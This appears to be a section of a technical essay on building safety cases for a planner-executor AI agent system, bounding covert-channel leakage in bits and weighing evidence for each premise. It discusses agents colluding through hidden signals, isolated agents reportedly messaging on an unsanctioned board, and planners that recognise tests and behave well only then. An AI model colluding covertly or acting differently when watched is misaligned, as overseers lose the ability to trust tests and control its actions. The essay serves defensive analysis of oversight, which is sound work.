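Clymer and colleagues propose six steps for making a safety case for an AI system. The developer defines the system and the deployment decision, specifies which outcomes are unacceptable, justifies assumptions about the setting, and divides the system into parts. The developer then assesses what each part could do alone and, finally, what the parts could do together. A leakage bound belongs in this last step, and it does not help if the executor could cause the harm without the planner.

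AI companies have only begun to use safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

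### A sample argument for the planner and executor

Suppose the planner can read the encryption key to an archive of customer records, which the executor must not open. The key is 128 random bits, and the company replaces it after every episode. A canonical interface delivers exactly ten messages per episode at fixed times, each in one of 17 forms, and it sends the standard rejection when the planner is silent. The company resets the executor between episodes.

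The developer claims that the planner can't secretly enable the executor to open the archive during an episode. The argument has five premises:

1. **Harm threshold:** to open the archive, the executor needs at least 78 bits of information about the key from the planner.
2. **Leakage bound:** the messages in an episode carry at most 41 bits.
3. **Separation:** no other route connects the planner to the executor.
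4. **Same system:** the agents and software in use are the ones that the developer analysed and tested.
5. **Recognition:** an overseer reading the messages would recognise a harmful plan if the planner wrote it openly.

The threshold is 78 bits rather than 128 because the executor can guess the other 50. In this example, it has enough compute for about 2⁵⁰ guesses per episode. Each of the ten messages takes one of 17 forms, so together they carry at most 10 × log₂ 17 ≈ 40.9 bits, about 37 below the threshold. Each missing bit halves the executor's chance of success, which leaves a chance of about 1 in 150 billion.

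The harm threshold has to count only the bits that the executor can't work out for itself by guessing, or the argument would be unsafe. With 20 messages per episode, the leakage limit would be 82 bits, well below the key's 128. But the remaining 46 bits correspond to about 84 trillion possible keys, and at a billion guesses per second the executor could try them all in a day.

### Why an average limit supports a weaker conclusion

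The 41-bit limit holds in every episode. The bound based on routing errors looks much tighter. For the leaking planner in Pandey and colleagues' experiment, it was 0.163 bits per message, or 1.63 bits over ten messages. But this bound is an average, so a few episodes could still leak the whole key.

A version of Fano's inequality shows how much this matters. Let b be the average leakage in bits and p the chance that the executor finds the key within its 2⁵⁰ guesses. When it succeeds, the messages can have left at most 50 bits of uncertainty. When it fails, they can have left at most 128. Whether it succeeds is itself a yes-or-no question, worth at most 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is at least 128 − b, so

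128 − b ≤ 1 + 50p + 128(1 − p)

which rearranges to

p ≤ (b + 1) / 78

With b at 1.63 bits on average, the executor's chance of success could be as high as 3.4%. The 41-bit cap allows 25 times as many bits but puts the chance at 1 in 150 billion. A developer should therefore state whether the leakage premise limits the average or sets a cap. The argument that at most b bits leak, and that b is less than k, is strong if b is a cap but weak if b is an average, unless b is a tiny fraction of k.

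### How many hidden bits a harm needs

The same 41-bit cap rules out some harms and does nothing about others.

| What the executor lacks | Bits it needs | Does a 41-bit cap rule this out? |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20-word instruction from a list of 1,000 words | 199 | Yes |
| A 128-bit key, with 2⁵⁰ guesses | 78 | Yes |
| A choice among 1,000 plans that both agents know | 10 | No |
| One fair private fact | 1 | No |
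| A signal to begin an agreed action, used in one episode in 1,000 | 0.01 on average | No |

A detailed plan may not belong in the first row, even though it takes many words to write down. Language models share a great deal of knowledge, so an executor that knows the aim may be able to work out most of the steps. The threshold is the part of the plan that it couldn't reconstruct, which may be very small. If both agents already know the plan, the planner only has to pick it out or signal when to start.

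Schroeder de Witt makes the same point about secrets. Two capable agents may both recognise which fact about a customer would do the most damage if leaked, such as a diagnosis or a likely loan default. The planner then doesn't need to identify the fact it is sending, so it can use the channel's entire capacity for the fact itself. A program that leaks at random would be more likely to use its few bits on something harmless.

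Schroeder de Witt uses this to derive a condition for inferring a limit on harm from a limit on capacity. The developer has to show that the sender doesn't choose strategically what to leak, that the agents lack the shared knowledge needed to settle on a harmful fact, or that the remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact. Ordinary limits often bring capacity below that entropy when the harm depends on a large part of a record, but rarely when it depends on one yes-or-no answer.

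The executor's guess can still be harmful when the channel's capacity is below the fact's entropy. A leak of 0.1 bits about a fair private bit can raise the accuracy of a guess from 50% to 68%. Rare facts also have little entropy. If 1% of customers have a legal dispute, learning whether a given customer has one provides only 0.08 bits on average, so a planner could disclose the answer every time and stay within a budget of 0.1 bits.

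A useful channel can hardly be narrow enough to block the signal to begin, since an interface with just two forms could carry it. If both agents can see some public event and treat it as the signal, they might not need a message at all, and the threshold is then zero bits. To prevent these harms, the company has to restrict what the executor can do, for example by denying it access to the archive. Schroeder de Witt similarly concludes that designers may need to limit the harm directly, because they can't guarantee that no signal gets through.

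### The 1985 guidance on covert channels

Security engineers have accepted a stated amount of leakage before. In 1985 the US Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, often called the Orange Book, for computers that handled classified information. Its guidance on covert channels recognised that closing every channel would slow the system for legitimate users, and it offered three benchmarks:

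| Capacity of the covert channel | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | High; a system with such a channel should not be called secure |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |
| Above 1 bit per 10 seconds | The system should be able to audit use of the channel where possible |

The figure of 100 bits per second was roughly the speed of many older computer terminals. The rationale in the guidance was that a system could hardly be secure if it leaked data as fast as a common device normally displayed it.

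These benchmarks limit the rate of leakage, but a safety case for agents usually needs a limit on the total. At 1 bit per second, a 128-bit key leaks in about two minutes, and 86,400 bits leak in a day. If an episode in the sample argument lasts an hour, its 41-bit cap averages about 0.01 bits per second, which is about a hundredth of the guidance's acceptable rate and a ninth of its threshold for auditing. Yet 41 bits are more than enough to reveal a customer's legal dispute.

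A rate of 1 bit per second made more sense for protecting large collections of documents. The Orange Book is therefore a useful precedent for stating a tolerated leak and auditing what remains, but its numbers don't transfer to small secrets. An overseer of agents also has to decide when the count restarts. In the sample argument, it restarts when the key is replaced and the executor is reset.

### Matching the premises to evidence

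Each premise needs its own kind of evidence, and a good result for one can't make up for missing evidence on another.

| Premise | Evidence that can support it | Evidence that can't support it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | Calculation of what the executor lacks; trials with partial information | Any measurement of the planner's messages |
| Leakage bound | A count of possible messages; measured routing errors; trials with known secrets, plus an assumption about decoders | Unchanged behaviour after rewording; logs without the private states |
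| Separation | A design without shared files, tools or memory; a search that finds planted routes | Any test of the messages |
| Same system | Matching versions; tests repeated after updates; spot checks during use | Tests before release |
| Recognition | Harmful plans planted in logs, read by people who don't know where they are | Overseers' belief that the messages look normal |

A developer can calculate the harm threshold for a random key, but finding the threshold for a plan requires testing the executor. A tester could give the executor hints of different lengths to find the shortest one that lets it carry out the plan. If a 30-bit hint works, the threshold is at most 30 bits. But if the 20-bit hints fail, a better 20-bit hint might still work, so the trials tend to overestimate the threshold, which is the dangerous direction. Clymer and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in showing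 that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since careful prompting can greatly improve performance. They recommend training the model on examples of the task before concluding that it can't do it.

The leakage bound also has to cover the same information as the threshold. Trials with a private bit set by a coin flip measure what messages reveal about that bit, but they don't bound how much the planner could convey about a plan of its own, which appears in none of the records. Counting the possible forms a message can take does bound this, because the count limits what messages can reveal about anything.

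Separation has the worst record in practice. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI has since written that developers should not rely on closed test environments alone to contain highly capable models. It now has teams of its strongest models try to contact agents they should be isolated from.

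If such a search finds no route, that is another null result, and it needs a positive control, here planted routes that the searchers must find. Clymer and colleagues accept that any team of searchers will miss some strategies, and say the developer must argue that the team is about as good at finding them as the users and AI systems it stands in for. Schroeder de Witt adds that an overseer can't pose as one of the agents to look for hidden contact if the agents can verify each other's identity.

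How much the argument depends on the overseer recognizing harmful messages varies with the channel. The interface's 41-bit cap covers everything the executor receives, whether or not a person can read it, so the claim about the key would hold even with a careless overseer. In a free-text channel, a developer may be able to bound only the information that the wording adds to the meaning. The planner could then write the harmful plan in plain words without exceeding that bound, and only an attentive reader would stop it. Even an attentive reader can't recognize messages that are harmful only because of when the planner chooses to send them.

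### Combining premises held at 95% confidence

Two of these premises can rest on samples. Suppose a tester finds no wrong forms in 60 episodes, which gives 95% confidence that at most 5% of episodes contain any. Suppose also that overseers recognise all 60 harmful plans planted in their logs, which gives 95% confidence that they miss at most 5% of plans like these. Each method produces a false limit in at most 5% of repeated experiments. In the worst case the two errors never occur together, so at least one limit is false up to 10% of the time:

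confidence in both ≥ 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.90

If the errors were independent, joint confidence in the two premises would be 90.25%, only slightly above the 90% guaranteed without that assumption. To have 95% confidence in both, the tester can establish each at 97.5%, which takes 72 clean trials instead of 60. Five premises at 95% each would guarantee only 75% joint confidence, and each would need 99% to bring it back to 95%.

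More trials are a cheap remedy for sampling error, but the other premises have no sample behind them. There is no population of systems from which a tester could draw to learn how often a list of routes is complete. Clymer and colleagues describe attaching a probability to each claim and combining them as optional. For separation, such a probability is a judgement, and it may matter more than every calculated figure in the case. If an evaluator sees a 5% chance that an unlisted route exists, then

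chance of harm ≤ 5% + 1 in 150 billion

as long as the other premises hold. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. An argument with this much doubt about separation could not meet such a standard by itself, however tight its leakage bound. The developer would need further evidence, such as reasons to think that the planner would not try to use another route.

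### Agents that behave differently in tests

A bound measured in trials relies on the assumption that test episodes resemble real ones. That assumption can fail without any deception. Clymer and colleagues describe *distribution shift*, in which conditions in use differ from those in the test, and *black swans*, which are inputs too rare to appear in a test but common enough to appear in use. For example, a fault that makes the planner leak in one episode in 10,000 would have about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 test episodes, but would appear about ten times in 100,000 real ones.

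A more serious failure occurs if the planner recognises tests and behaves well during them. Suppose it recognises a share r of test messages and avoids wrong forms in those. Only the remaining n(1 − r) messages then show how it behaves in use, and the rule of three becomes

rate of wrong forms ≤ 3 / [ n(1 − r) ]

With 600 clean messages and r at 90%, the limit rises from 0.5% to 5%, and the bound on leakage about a fair private bit rises from 0.01 to 0.1 bits. At 99%, only six messages remain, which is too few for a useful limit. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and to set thresholds that block further progress. A tester who looks for such recognition in a model's written reasoning will miss any that the model doesn't write down, so the measured r may be too low.

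The 41-bit cap avoids this problem because a planner that recognises every test can still choose from only 17 forms afterwards. For the cap, the same-system premise covers only the interface and its settings, which engineers can compare line by line with the tested version.

Retraining the planner leaves the cap unchanged but invalidates the measured rate of routing errors and every trial with decoders. Retraining the executor can lower the harm threshold while the leakage bound stays the same. For example, an executor that can make a thousand times as many guesses needs 68 bits instead of 78, and one that plans better may need a much shorter hint. If the designers expand the interface from 17 forms to 1,000, ten messages can carry almost 100 bits, which exceeds the threshold, so the safety argument fails. Tailor likewise warns that a certified claim changes whenever the system's rules or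 boundary change.

Clymer and colleagues recommend approving a system for a limited period, having auditors monitor it throughout, and revoking approval if new evidence undermines the safety case. A safety case that relies on leakage bounds should state which changes to the system would invalidate each premise. Otherwise a developer could update the executor and keep citing a threshold measured on the previous version.

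### Assurance or false precision

Researchers disagree about how much a bound is worth when it rests on untested assumptions. Tailor argues that claims about covert channels are defensible only if software enforces the rules and the designer gives an explicit number for every channel that remains open, which lets critics challenge each number. It treats measured decoder results as evidence, not proof, and draws no security conclusion when they conflict with the enforced checks.

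The opposing worry is that people will trust a leakage bound more than its assumptions justify. Schroeder de Witt says designers often treat limits on information alone as guarantees about outcomes. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who found that safety arguments often leave out important considerations and that evaluators may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern after investigating the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that focus on how a system could fail.

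Both positions are partly right. In the sample argument, reporting "1 in 150 billion" as the chance that the executor opens the archive would be false precision, because that figure assumes perfect separation. But the cap may still have removed most of the risk. Suppose that before the cap, an evaluator estimated a 30% chance of a leak through the messages and a 5% chance of one by another route. The cap lowers the total from at most 35% to about 5%. If the estimates had instead been 1% through the messages and 30% by other routes, the cap would barely help, and the developer would have done better to work on separation.

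Some untested assumptions can also be badly wrong without affecting the conclusion. Suppose the designer allowed 0.01 bits per message for timing, but the executor can distinguish two arrival times, which conveys 1 bit per message. Over ten messages, the total rises from 41 to 51 bits. The executor is still 27 bits short, and its chance of success is about 1 in 150 million. If the secret were a single private bit, the same hundredfold error would allow it to leak completely. A developer can therefore answer part of the objection by showing how wrong each assumed number could be before the argument fails.

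This kind of check works only for assumptions that the developer has written down. To find the missing ones, Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators commission a risk case from independent experts and weigh it against the developer's safety case. Experts could challenge the sample argument without disputing the 41 bits, for example by finding a file that both agents can open or an unencrypted copy of the archive.
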